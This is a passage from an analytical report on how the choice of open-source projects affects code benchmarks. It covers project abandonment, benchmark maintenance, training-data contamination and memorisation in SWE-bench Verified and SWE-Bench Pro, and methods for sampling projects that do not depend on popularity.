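even with perfect GitHub data. This affects their main result. A measure called version lag rates a package as low-risk if the installed version is at or near the latest one. An abandoned package whose final version is installed will always pass, because no newer version will appear. Panter and Eisty moved 62.2% of these "low-risk" packages to high risk. On average, the packages they moved had gone 2,019 days without a commit, but their owners had archived only 9.8% of them. Some of the others may simply be finished.

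A better test is whether anyone deals with serious bug reports. This test can't be used on a project that receives none, so a benchmark maker has to read the code or ask the developer instead.

Whether a finished project belongs in a benchmark depends on the task. It can't supply new issues for a benchmark like SWE-bench-Live, but it may be an excellent source for BinMetric, because many products that analysts examine still contain old, stable C libraries. Shang and colleagues' definition would exclude it, since they want regularly updated projects that reflect current practice. That requirement makes sense for a test of modern programming, but less so for reverse engineering, where much of the software is old.

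### Maintaining the benchmark itself

A benchmark built from well-maintained projects can still fall into neglect. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) scored 24 AI benchmarks on 46 criteria, giving each 0, 5, 10 or 15 points. For maintenance, they asked whether the makers check that the code still works, offer a way to report problems and name a person to contact. The average maintenance score was 9.6, just below the 10 points they consider reasonably good. The average for implementation was lower, at 6.2. Seventeen of the benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their original results, and four more had a script that reproduced only some of the results. Without a complete script, it is hard to tell whether a later change in scores comes from the models or from the benchmark's code.

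*Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* (Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 273 code benchmarks and found that many of these, too, had received few or no updates after release. Popular benchmarks were not clearly better maintained than others.

Uncorrected errors in a benchmark can spread, as they did with HumanEval. One of its problems asks for the median of −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20, and gives the answer as 15. The correct answer is 8, midway between the two middle numbers, 6 and 10. When Koohestani and colleagues gave ChatGPT the problem in 2023, it repeated the wrong answer, a sign that it may have seen the benchmark in training. Versions of HumanEval in other languages kept the original's faults, and some people who added tests used its incorrect solutions to generate the expected results.

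After Koohestani and colleagues corrected the set, added tests and made the problems harder, the average score of ten models fell by 31.22%. Because they made these changes together, the drop doesn't show how much the errors had inflated the old scores.

A benchmark's selection of projects also becomes outdated. Of the 2,927 popular projects that Coelho and colleagues classified as active in November 2017, 16% had become unmaintained a year later (counting finished projects as unmaintained). At that rate, a benchmark that starts with 20 active projects would have about 17 after one year and about eight after five (20 × 0.84⁵ ≈ 8.4). The existing tasks would still work, but they would become less representative of current software.

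Replacing projects or correcting tasks makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Reuel and colleagues recommend giving a corrected task a new version number and releasing a new version of the whole benchmark after major changes. Benchmark developers can then run a few older models on both versions to see how much the change in tasks affects scores.

At some point, retiring a benchmark is better than repairing it. Reuel and colleagues ask makers who stop maintaining a benchmark to post a notice in all its official materials. People downloaded HumanEval 82,000 times from Hugging Face in July 2025, although the best models already scored close to 100%. A notice on the download page would reach those users more reliably than another paper about the benchmark's faults.

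## What do scores on popular projects say about how a model handles other code?

A high score on popular projects shows that a model can fix code it has probably seen before. Whether it can also fix other code depends on how much it relied on memory and whether the other code is harder for other reasons.

### Why popular projects leak

A language model is more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times in its training text. Django's source code is on GitHub in the original repository, in thousands of forks and in other projects that include a copy. Tutorials quote it, release notes describe its changes, and programmers discuss its bugs on Stack Overflow. Once Django became part of SWE-bench, people also published the tasks and their solutions. An insurer's billing system is not copied and discussed in public like this. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for contamination in SWE-bench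 Verified, saying that model developers find it hard to keep such widely used and discussed code out of their training data.

A model may remember the fix for a particular bug, in which case solving that task shows almost nothing about its ability. It may instead remember only the project's layout and vocabulary, such as which file handles database queries. That knowledge helps anyone who works on Django, but not a company with private code.

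Direct evidence that benchmark problems leaked into a model's training data is rare because most AI companies don't publish that data. The training data for StarCoder, an open code model, is public. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) reports that Zhou and colleagues searched it and found that 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified had leaked into it. For most other models, researchers have to infer recall from what a model can do when it is given too little information to solve a problem.

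### Naming the file without seeing the project

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked for the path of the file that needed changing. The models couldn't see the code or a list of files. The averages below come from the published results for each model.

| Source of the issues | Average correct | Range |
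|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 60–76% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 64% | 57–71% |
| Newer issues from the same 12 projects | 50% | 43–59% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 50% | 46–56% |
| Eleven C# projects | 25% | 20–36% |

Some issues reveal the answer by naming a file or quoting an import statement, including 27% of those in SWE-bench Verified. Excluding such issues lowers the averages for the first four rows to 59%, 57%, 39% and 37%, but the gap remains.

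Liang and colleagues conclude that the models remember both individual tasks and the 12 projects in general. The evidence is better for memory of individual tasks. If the models knew the 12 projects unusually well, they should do better on new issues from those projects than on issues from the seven other popular projects, and they don't. However, if the issues from the other seven are older, memory of individual fixes may have raised the figure for those projects. Still, the models name the right file half the time without seeing the project, which suggests they know a lot about how popular Python projects are laid out. The figure for the C# projects is lower. They have about as many files, so size doesn't explain the difference, though the language might.

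Prathifkumar and colleagues ran a similar test on two Claude models from Anthropic, with and without a list of the project's files. They compared SWE-bench Verified with BeetleBox, a collection of bugs, and with *SWE-rebench* (2025), a benchmark that keeps adding new tasks automatically. The table shows how often the models named at least one of the right files:

| Source of the issues | Issue text only | With a list of files |
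|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 issues | 71–73% | 82–84% |
| BeetleBox, 500 issues from five other popular projects | 43–45% | 60–69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025, 109 issues | 35–39% | 82–87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025, 50 issues | 30–34% | 70–74% |

The first column again suggests recall. The second suggests that recall matters less in normal use, because giving the models a list of files was enough to close the gap between SWE-bench Verified and the January tasks. Agents can normally list a project's files, so remembering a path may save them some searching without determining whether they find the bug. The paper emphasises a larger gap, with models naming every file in the fix about 64% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 12% on BeetleBox. But naming every file is easier when a fix touches fewer files, and the researchers didn't adjust for this.

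Liang and colleagues also tested for memorized text by showing eight models the lines just before each change in SWE-bench Verified, without the issue, and asking them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and the other models in 12% to 21%. Some of these matches may be good guesses, since Deng and colleagues point out that 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines.

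A comparison between old and new tasks is more convincing. Liang and colleagues removed whole functions and asked Claude 4 Opus to restore them. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in its answers matched the human fix, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects.

### Disguising the project

These experiments show that models remember things, but not how much their memory adds to a benchmark score. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested this by disguising the projects in SWE-bench Verified while leaving the bugs in place. They made four kinds of change:

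- A language model rewrote the issue in different words.
- A translation program gave the project's files, classes and functions new names. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The program translated the agent's commands back, so the original code still ran underneath.
- Functions and classes near the bug appeared in a different order.
- An AI agent rewrote the code around the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same, including the bug.

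They checked the last two kinds of change by running the project's tests. Tests that passed before the change still had to pass, and those that exposed the bug still had to fail.

| Model and tasks | Solved, original | Solved, disguised | Increase in steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| GPT 5.1, Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
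| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 Verified tasks | 56.7% | 42.3% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026 | 17.3% | 17.3% | 8% |

The disguise lowered the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 6 to 14 percentage points. Gemini's drop is probably larger partly because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the three models tested on each change separately, the new names alone lowered scores by 6 to 7 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by 2 points or less.

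The models also had to search much more in the disguised projects. In one Django task, an agent working in the original project went straight to the relevant file and finished in 37 steps. In the disguised version, it took 217 steps, mostly exploring, to reach the same fix.

The disguise may make any project harder, remembered or not, since replacing a descriptive name like `QuerySet` with a misleading one like `LedgerSuite` would make the code harder for a human newcomer too. The last row of the table is meant to address this objection. GPT-5.4-mini came out before those tasks existed, and its score on them didn't change. But it solved only 19 of the 110. A loss in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have left it with 14 or 15, and chance could easily hide a drop that small. The number of steps is better evidence, since it rose by 8% on the new tasks and 76% on the old ones.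 Chen, Yang and colleagues also report that the extra effort on the new tasks was greater in older, widely used projects, as one would expect if popularity leads to familiarity.

The same figures roughly show how much of the gap between old and new tasks comes from recognising the project. In the same agent software, GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% on the new tasks, a gap of 29.5 points. The disguise lowered the score on the old tasks by 11.2 points, or 38% of the gap. The other 18.3 points must come from the new tasks being harder or from memories that the disguise doesn't block, such as the general idea of a fix. The old tasks were still much easier for this model when disguised, so the whole gap shouldn't be attributed to recall.

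### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. It had found the faulty tests described earlier, and also that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a setting called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this setting around version 4.1, information that could have come only from training.

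OpenAI then had GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out what they had memorized. Each model could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks. Gemini produced one task's description and complete fix from only its identification number. OpenAI published the worst examples but not how many tasks each model had memorized, so its statement shows that contamination exists across companies but not how extensive it is.

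The faulty tests compound the effect of contamination, because when a test requires a name that the task doesn't mention, nearly every model fails unless it remembers the name. OpenAI found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a model that had never seen the benchmark would struggle to score much above 84%. The leading score at the time was 80.9%, so close to that level that small differences between models may reflect their training data more than their skill.

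OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but only until 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That score is suspiciously high given OpenAI's audit, in which engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks sound. For another 9.4%, their most common complaint was that the tests were too lenient. A model that passed all the tasks in both groups would score about 75%, so the best model must also have passed some that the engineers faulted for overly strict tests or for incomplete or misleading instructions. The model may have worked out the hidden requirements from nearby code or remembered them, or the engineers may have been too harsh.

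A separate audit on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written. It suggested that these tasks test whether a model has memorised them or can guess what the maintainers wanted.

Both benchmarks remain in use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, still has a page on *SWE-bench Verified*, though it labels the benchmark "Flawed". *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model, includes a score on SWE-Bench Pro, but its researchers first changed the set-up so that agents couldn't find the answer in the project's commit history. The answer was in the files that the agent received, so this leak is unrelated to training.

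### Newer tasks

One way to limit recall is to use tasks that appeared after a model's training data was collected. Code2Bench, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live do this, and EvoCodeBench, an earlier code-generation benchmark, was meant to have a new version about every six months.

Using recent issues protects against contamination only until the next generation of models. The smaller "lite" version of Zhang and colleagues' SWE-bench-Live, for example, draws on issues from October 2024 to March 2025. These were new to the models of early 2025, but a model trained in 2026 may have seen all of them. Even a regularly updated benchmark therefore offers this protection only when its tasks are newer than the model's training data, and anyone quoting a score from it should give both dates.

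A new task can still come from a familiar project. A bug reported in Django last week has a new fix, but the surrounding code appears many times in models' training data, which may help them locate the bug. Adding recent tasks therefore guards mainly against memorized fixes. To measure how a model handles unfamiliar code, a benchmark also needs projects that weren't in the model's training data.

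Refreshing a benchmark's tasks also makes its scores harder to compare over time. If scores fall from one batch to the next, the new tasks may be harder, or the old ones may have leaked into training data. SWE-rebench uses one simple agent with identical instructions for every model and runs each model five times, which makes it easier to tell a real change from luck.

*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes DeepSWE, a benchmark that takes another approach. Its makers wrote 113 new tasks for 91 open-source projects and never contributed their solutions to them, so there was no public fix to memorise when the benchmark came out, although the code around each task is public.

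### Licences and private code

SWE-Bench Pro's public projects have copyleft licences, and were chosen in the hope that this would keep them out of training data. OpenAI questioned models about SWE-Bench Pro in the same way as it had for SWE-bench Verified. It found some contamination, but less often and in milder forms, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. The licences may not explain the difference, because SWE-Bench Pro was also newer and its tasks had had less time to spread.

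SWE-Bench Pro holds back 858 tasks from 12 copyleft projects outside its public set to check for overfitting. This could become a good test because the hidden projects were chosen by the same rules as those in the public set. If new models improve only on the public tasks, the likely cause is exposure to the benchmark. But the hidden tasks also come from public code, so the comparison wouldn't show how much models benefit from having seen the projects themselves.

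Private code gives stronger protection. SWE-Bench Pro has 276 tasks from start-ups' own projects, and two of the models that Deng and colleagues tested appear in the results for both the public and the private tasks:

| Model | Public projects | Private projects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 9.1% | 33.6 points |
| GPT-5 (high) | 41.8% | 15.7% | 26.1 points |

Both models did far worse on private code, and their ranking reversed. Recall alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop, given that disguising SWE-bench Verified, a more contaminated benchmark, lowered models' scores by only 6 to 14 points. The start-ups' tasks may be harder, or have less documentation and stricter tests. The limits on the agents may also have differed between the two sets of results. Private code isn't always harder for models, either, as the C# results in the Microsoft comparison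 showed.

A fairer comparison would match each private task with a public one of similar size, language and difficulty, or have engineers estimate how long each task would take. *Multi-SWE-bench* has such estimates, though only for public projects. It adds SWE-bench Verified's 500 Python tasks for comparison and groups all the tasks by how long a human would need. On tasks of 15 minutes or less, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the OpenHands agent solved 72% in Python, 48% in Java, 21% in Rust and 11% in Go, so Python's lead doesn't come only from a larger share of quick tasks. Contamination doesn't explain all of it either, because the agent was designed for Python and models see a lot of Python in training.

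### Do scores rise with stars?

If models are more familiar with popular projects, they should do better on projects with more stars. *Multi-SWE-bench* plotted its 39 projects by stars and forks and found that agents tended to succeed more often on projects with more of both. The pattern was clear for two of the three agent systems and faint for the third. But the paper gives no correlation coefficient, and the projects also differ in language and difficulty. Success also tended to fall as projects got larger and mixed more programming languages.

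*Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested models on questions that programmers had asked on Stack Overflow about software projects. Stars and forks had correlations below 0.22 with answer quality, so neither count explained as much as 5% of the variation (0.22² ≈ 0.048). But the study found strong signs of memorization. Some answers nearly repeated the accepted ones from Stack Overflow, and scores fell on questions posted after the models' training data ended.

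So a project's star count is a poor guide to whether a model has memorised a particular answer. Memorisation seems to depend more on when the answer appeared and how widely people copied it. An old question about a little-known project can leak into training data as thoroughly as one about a famous project.

Stars may still be a reasonable guide to whether a model knows a project at all. *AgentLTL* (2026), a study of whether AI agents follow prescribed procedures, selected 16 Python projects from across the range of star counts, on the assumption that models have probably memorised the most popular projects and probably not the least popular. Each project has ten questions, all asking where in the project a certain name is defined. Other benchmark makers avoid memorisation by choosing obscure projects. SWE-QA-Pro uses 26 little-known ones for its questions about code, according to *Code-QA-Bench*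 (2026). *Code-QA-Bench* instead keeps SWE-bench projects and measures memorisation by comparing answers under three conditions.

### Does compiling the code hide it?

BinMetric uses popular C projects, which are as likely as any to be in training data. Shang and colleagues argue that their questions are still unlikely to be there, because models are given only text recovered from the compiled programs, without the original names. They also searched Google for exact matches to this text and dropped any code that turned up.

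The search is weak evidence that a model has never seen the source code. Shang and colleagues had only just produced the text they searched for, so we would expect Google to find almost none of it. They also searched for the question, whereas the main risk is that the model has seen the answer. In the decompilation task, the question is the compiled code and the answer is the projects' own source code, which is widely available online.

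Removing the names does help. In Chen, Yang and colleagues' experiment, losing names hurt models' performance more than losing any other cue. But compiled code keeps other clues, such as the text of error messages and the fixed numbers that many encryption algorithms use. A model that recognises a function from these could write out the source from memory.

Human analysts recognise common libraries, and it saves them a lot of work, so a model that does the same isn't necessarily cheating. But someone who wants to analyse new malware needs to know how the model does on code it can't recognise. BinMetric could test this by adding functions from private projects, or ones written after the models' training dates, compiling them in the same way and comparing the scores.

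### Are tasks from real projects realistic?

Even if a model has no memory of a project, the benchmark tasks differ from ordinary work. Epoch AI notes that SWE-bench Verified mostly tests simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects. Programmers also add features, reorganise code and decide what to build. *Multi-SWE-bench* estimates that a human could finish 194 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (39%) in 15 minutes or less, and that only 45 would take an hour or more.

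*Multi-SWE-bench* includes new features and improvements to existing ones, and reports that models are best at fixing bugs, but its figures don't establish this. For Java, with one of the agents, it gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rates as 17.97% for bug fixes, 3.91% for new features and 1.56% for improvements. These add up to 23.44%, the model's success rate on all the Java tasks, so each must be the number of solved tasks of that type divided by the total number of Java tasks. Bug fixes may have the highest figure only because there are more of them.

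Benchmark tasks can also be described differently from everyday requests. An issue is a message to maintainers who know the project, and it often includes an error message and steps to reproduce the problem. The issues in SWE-bench Verified average about 450 tokens. A developer who asks an assistant for help may type a single line, such as "the export is slow again", and expect the assistant to look at the open file or ask what they mean. A model in a benchmark usually starts with more text but can't ask questions about it. SWE-Bench Pro adds a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of the functions that its tests use. This makes the grading fairer but, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out the work of finding out what the user wants.

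Finally, a maintainer might not accept a patch that passes the tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 highest-ranked agents, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. Some of the new tests could be too strict, as some of the original ones were, but the result shows how much a ranking can depend on the tests alone.

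Maintainers also reject patches that work. They may find the code hard to read or inconsistent with the rest of the project, or they may prefer a different solution. Tests rarely check any of this, though some newer benchmarks, such as Cognition's FrontierCode, try to.

The most direct way to check a benchmark is to compare models' scores with their performance at work. RepoMasterEval, which tests whether models can fill in missing code in real Python and TypeScript projects, reports a high correlation between the two from a month of use at a partner company. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single company, and filling in a few lines is a much narrower task than resolving an issue. The benchmark might predict little about agents that work alone for hours.

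### Does the choice of projects change the ranking?

A company choosing between two models cares less about their exact scores than about which would do better on its own code. If every model loses 20 points on unfamiliar projects, a benchmark of popular projects will still rank the models correctly. The ranking changes only if some models lose more than others. Suppose model A solves 60% of tasks in popular projects and model B solves 55%. If A loses 12 points on other projects and B loses 4, B leads by 51% to 48%.

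Some models will probably lose more than others on private projects, because models differ in how much they memorise. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asked models to rebuild 186 public projects from written specifications, then measured how many 12-token sequences in each result also appeared in the original code. Three of Anthropic's models (Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) each had 24 to 30 tasks in which more than half of the sequences matched. Eight other models had none. If remembered code helps to pass the tests, those three models have an advantage on public projects that they would lose on private ones.

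Rankings changed in two of the comparisons above, but neither change is conclusive. GPT-5.4-mini was 2.2 points ahead of GPT 5.1 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.6 points behind once the projects were disguised, a gap of only about three tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 changed places by a wider margin between public and private code, but the two sets of tasks also differed in many other ways.

To show that the choice of projects alone changes rankings, researchers would need two groups of projects, one popular and one not, and would have to keep the following the same in both:

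- the programming language and the size of the projects
- the type of task, and the time it would take a human
- how clearly the issues describe the problem
- the strictness of the tests
- the agent software, its instructions and its limits on time and cost
- the age of the tasks compared with the models' training data

Researchers comparing popular projects with other projects would also have to decide whether to remove the effect of a model's familiarity with the code. Keeping it would show how the model's performance would change on a company's own code. Disguising the code in both groups would show whether popular projects favour some models for other reasons, such as cleaner code or better documentation.

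The experiment would have to be large. Suppose two models each solve about half of the tasks, and the researchers want to detect a five-point change in the gap between them. If the results are independent and each group has *n* tasks, the standard error of that change is

√(4 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *n*) = 1 / √*n*,

so for five points to be about twice the standard error, each group needs roughly 1,500 tasks. Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. But tasks from the same project also resemble each other, so 1,500 tasks from 12 projects would tell the researchers much less than 1,500 from several hundred.

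None of the studies described here meets all these conditions. Chen, Yang and colleagues kept the same tasks and projects but changed how the projects looked. *AgentLTL* uses the same kind of question for projects with very different star counts, but it has only 160 questions, and finding where a name is defined is a small part of programming. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* comes closest in scale. It compares SWE-bench with two automatically built benchmarks, one with 535 tasks from 44 projects and the other with 885 from 366. But the three sets differ in project size and fix complexity as well as popularity, so any of these could cause a change in the ranking between them.

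## How can projects be chosen without relying on popularity?

To find out whether popularity changes a benchmark's results, researchers need some projects that were not chosen for their popularity. They can draw at random from a defined population, pick projects that together resemble as much of that population as possible, measure quality in the code, or ask experts. They can also draw at random from projects above a low star threshold, which relies on popularity much less than a ranking does.

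### Defining a population and drawing from it

Maj and colleagues propose a five-step protocol for studies of large code collections, and it suits benchmarks equally well. One of their examples is a study of programs by students who are learning JavaScript:

1. State the population in a sentence, such as "programs written by students learning JavaScript".
2. Write a membership test, a procedure that decides from intrinsic attributes whether a project belongs. Here it could accept any project that consists of a single JavaScript file by a user with no earlier commits.
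3. Choose a sampling strategy, such as a random draw in which no project can come up twice.
4. Argue that the test and the strategy give a representative sample, and check the result. An expert with a new account would pass the test above, so somebody should read a few of the chosen programs.
5. Publish the code and data, so that others can repeat the selection exactly or change part of it.

Maj and colleagues went through four published studies and found that none explicitly discussed any of the first four steps. They had to work out, and sometimes guess, which population each study was about.

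Since GitHub's search doesn't cover intrinsic attributes, Maj and colleagues used CodeDJ, a system that downloads projects and calculates these attributes in advance. CodeDJ is slow, and they doubt that it could handle all of GitHub. The protocol also leaves the hardest decision, how to word the membership test, to the researcher. In one study by Maj and colleagues, a project counted as mature if it met any one of four conditions, such as 180 days of history or 10,000 lines of code, so a hobby project with only two commits six months apart would qualify.

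*Sound Empirical Evidence in Software Testing* (Fraser and Arcuri, 2012) introduced SF100, an early benchmark of randomly chosen projects for evaluating tools that write tests automatically. Fraser and Arcuri had looked at 44 evaluations of such tools and found none that justified its choice of code. Seventeen used only container classes, which hold lists and similar collections and are easy to test because they rarely touch files or networks.

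Fraser and Arcuri instead drew projects one at a time from the 48,109 Java projects on SourceForge, then the leading site for open-source software, until they had 100 they could use. They ran their own tool, EvoSuite, on all 8,784 classes (a class is a basic unit of Java code) and measured branch coverage, the share of the code's branches that the generated tests reached. Coverage averaged 90% on the 9.3% of classes that made no attempt to use files, networks or other outside resources, but only 48% across the whole sample. It was above 80% on 23 of the 100 projects, so they could have reported only those and still had a large and varied study.

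SF100 is less representative than its makers suggest in calling it a sound sample of open-source projects, because it covers only one language on one website. A random sample can also depend heavily on a single large project. In SF100, ifx-framework supplies 2,189 of the 8,784 classes and about a third of all the branches. A second draw would probably have missed it, and any average over classes could then have been quite different. Capping the number of tasks per project, as SWE-Bench Pro does, reduces this problem.

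A random sample can also include outdated projects if the list it is drawn from does. EvoSuite's *SF110 Corpus of Classes* says that its makers extended the set because SourceForge holds many old and stale projects. A follow-up by the same researchers, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Automated Unit Test Generation Using EvoSuite* (2014), added the ten most popular SourceForge projects and seven industrial ones, and concluded that the choice of projects can influence results.

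### Covering as much of the population as possible

Random draws waste effort when many projects are alike. If a population consists mostly of small Python libraries, a random sample of 20 will too, and it may contain no large C program at all. Nagappan, Zimmermann and Bird, in *Diversity in Software Engineering Research* (2013), offer a way to avoid this. They measure how much of a population a sample covers:

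coverage = |*N*(*p*₁) ∪ *N*(*p*₂) ∪ … ∪ *N*(*p*ₖ)| / |*U*|.

*U* is the population, and *N*(*p*₁) is the set of projects similar to the first chosen project, including that project. The union (∪) of these sets counts each project once, so coverage is the share of the population that is similar to at least one chosen project.

Two projects are similar if they match on every attribute the researcher considers relevant. To match on a category, such as the main programming language, both projects must have the same value. To match on a number, such as lines of code, the larger value may be at most about 3.2 (the square root of ten) times the smaller. A project with 10,000 lines therefore matches projects with roughly 3,200 to 32,000 lines on that attribute.

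In their worked example, the population has 50 projects, compared by number of developers and lines of code. Project A is similar to seven others, so choosing it covers 8/50, or 16%. Project B covers ten projects that A doesn't, including itself, so adding it raises coverage to 18/50, or 36%. Project C is so similar to A that adding it instead would cover only one more project, for 9/50, or 18%. Researchers can therefore start with the project that covers the most projects, then keep adding whichever one covers the most that are still uncovered.

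Nagappan and colleagues tried the procedure on 20,028 active projects listed by Ohloh, a site that tracked open-source software, using seven attributes:

| Projects chosen | Share of the population covered |
|---|---|
| 15 | 6.4% |
| 50 | 15.3% |
| 392 | 50% |
| 5,030 | 100% |

The figure for 15 projects is the sum of their published contributions. Each project adds less than the one before, so the first 20 would cover less than 8%. A benchmark the size of BinMetric can therefore cover only a small share of open-source software in general, however carefully its makers choose. It could cover a much larger share of a narrower population, or if coverage were measured on fewer attributes.

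The procedure also picks very different projects than a star ranking would. The first on its list is a Ruby library of 301 lines, and the first 15 together have fewer than 200,000 lines. By comparison, researchers studied 207 projects from this population in two years of papers at two leading conferences. Those projects included well-known ones such as the Apache web server and Firefox, and together they covered 9.15% of the population.

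A sample can cover a population without being representative of it, though the paper draws on both ideas. The blog Shape of Code objects that if 40% of a population has some property, about 40% of a representative sample should have it too. The coverage procedure doesn't aim for this, because it tries to avoid picking from the same group twice. This matters if somebody reports a plain average of scores. In the worked example, A stands for eight projects and B for ten, so a fairer average of a model's scores *a* and *b* would be (8*a* + 10*b*)/18.

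Even then, the result holds only if projects of similar size and language are also alike in whatever makes a task hard, and the coverage figure can't show whether they are. Researchers can also raise the figure by dropping an attribute or loosening the definition of "similar", so Nagappan and colleagues ask them to publish the attributes, the definition and the population. The calculation takes little computation, but it needs data on every project in the population, including those that won't be chosen.

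### Measuring quality in the code

Benchmark makers who care mainly about quality can measure it with tools that inspect the code. Hasabnis (2022), in *GitRank*, combines 14 measures into one ranking for projects in C and C++. Each measure first becomes a number from 0 to 100, according to where the project lies between the lowest and highest values in the set:

normalised value = 100 × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

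The 14 numbers then go into three scores:

- **Quality** is 100 minus the average of five numbers: the complexity of the functions, style errors per line, and security warnings per line at three levels of severity.
- **Maintainability** gives a weight of 51 to the maintainability index, an older formula based on the length and complexity of the code. Issues and pull requests closed in the past two years, one year and six months get 9 each. Those closed in the past month get 12, and so do commits per day.
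- **Popularity** is the average of subscribers, stars and forks per day.

The overall score is the average of the three scores, so popularity makes up a third of it and stars make up a ninth (11.1%). Serious security warnings are one of five measures in another third, so they count for only a fifteenth (6.7%). Hasabnis includes popularity partly because the npm registry also does, and describes the choice of measures as ad hoc. The maintainability weights reflect an untested judgement about importance, and they add up to 102 instead of 100.

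Popularity has even more influence in practice than these shares suggest. The published sample output gives quality, maintainability and overall scores for seven projects, from which the popularity scores follow. Three of them are StarRocks (a database), Apollo (software for self-driving cars) and ROOT (a data-analysis system for physicists):

| Project | Quality | Maintainability | Popularity (calculated) | Overall |
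|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarRocks | 97.9 | 66.4 | 81.4 | 81.9 |
| Apollo | 98.0 | 42.1 | 91.9 | 77.3 |
| ROOT | 96.9 | 61.6 | 5.2 | 54.6 |

All seven quality scores lie between 96.8 and 98.4, so they hardly affect the order, while popularity ranges from about 5 to 92. A few very bad projects elsewhere in the set can bunch the quality scores together like this, because the formula scores the other projects relative to them. Without popularity, ROOT would rank above Apollo, 79 to 70.

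Anyone who wants to rank projects by quality can use GitRank's quality score alone. Calculating it for 500 projects took only five machines and about an hour. Twelve projects dropped out because the tools couldn't read them.

Hasabnis then tested the ranking in a second paper, *Are Machine Programming Systems using Right Source-Code Measures to Select Code Repositories?* (2022). ControlFlag, a tool that finds typing errors in code, learns what normal code looks like from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Hasabnis ranked 500 such C++ projects with GitRank and split them into a top and a bottom half, then collected 250 more with fewer than 100 stars. ControlFlag learned from each group separately and had to recognise the code patterns in a Microsoft graphics library. The error rates below are averages per project, worked out from the published totals:

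| Training projects | Style errors per 1,000 lines | Security errors per 1,000 lines | Patterns it didn't recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitRank's top half, over 100 stars | 22 | 0.2 | 640 |
| GitRank's bottom half, over 100 stars | 48 | 1.1 | 831 |
| Fewer than 100 stars | 38 | 0.7 | 591 |

The top half has fewer errors than the bottom half partly because GitRank used those errors to rank the projects. The last row is more informative. Taken together, the 500 projects with more than 100 stars average 35 style errors and 0.7 security errors per 1,000 lines, almost the same as the less popular projects. ControlFlag also learned slightly more from the less popular group than from GitRank's top half, but the order reversed when it compared patterns in a more general form. ControlFlag was tested on only one library, so neither result is strong evidence about which projects are best for training.

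Automatic tools raise false alarms and can't judge whether a name is helpful or a design makes sense. Tests give better evidence about whether the code works, but somebody has to get them running first. Even with better tools, a benchmark limited to clean projects wouldn't show how models perform on messy ones. For a benchmark meant to represent ordinary software, it makes more sense to measure quality after sampling the projects and report models' scores on clean and messy code separately.

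### A low threshold and a random draw

The easiest way to improve on a star ranking is to set a low star threshold and draw projects at random from everything above it. *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?* did this with a threshold of 100 stars, and half of the repositories it drew had 211 stars or fewer. An existing search tool supplied the list, so the researchers didn't need to download and measure a million projects first.

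The results apply only to projects above the threshold, which is easy to forget when a sample is described as random. *On the Creation of Representative Samples of Software Repositories* (Ait, 2024) notes that few studies sample at random, and that some of those that do draw from lists that were already biased. A list restricted to projects with at least 100 stars is biased in this way unless the researchers define their population as projects with at least 100 stars.

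Drawing projects at random above a low star threshold can still give very different results from using famous projects. *Build-Bench* (Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can compile open-source C and C++ projects. An earlier benchmark had used 100 well-known projects with over 8,000 stars on average. *Build-Bench* set a minimum of 50 stars, filtered out homework by keyword and drew 385 projects, most of which had between 50 and 500 stars. CompileAgent, which had compiled 89% of the well-known projects, compiled about half of the *Build-Bench* projects that people had been able to build. Famous projects tend to have better instructions, and models may have memorized how to build them. The two tests may also have differed in other ways, such as the model behind the agent.

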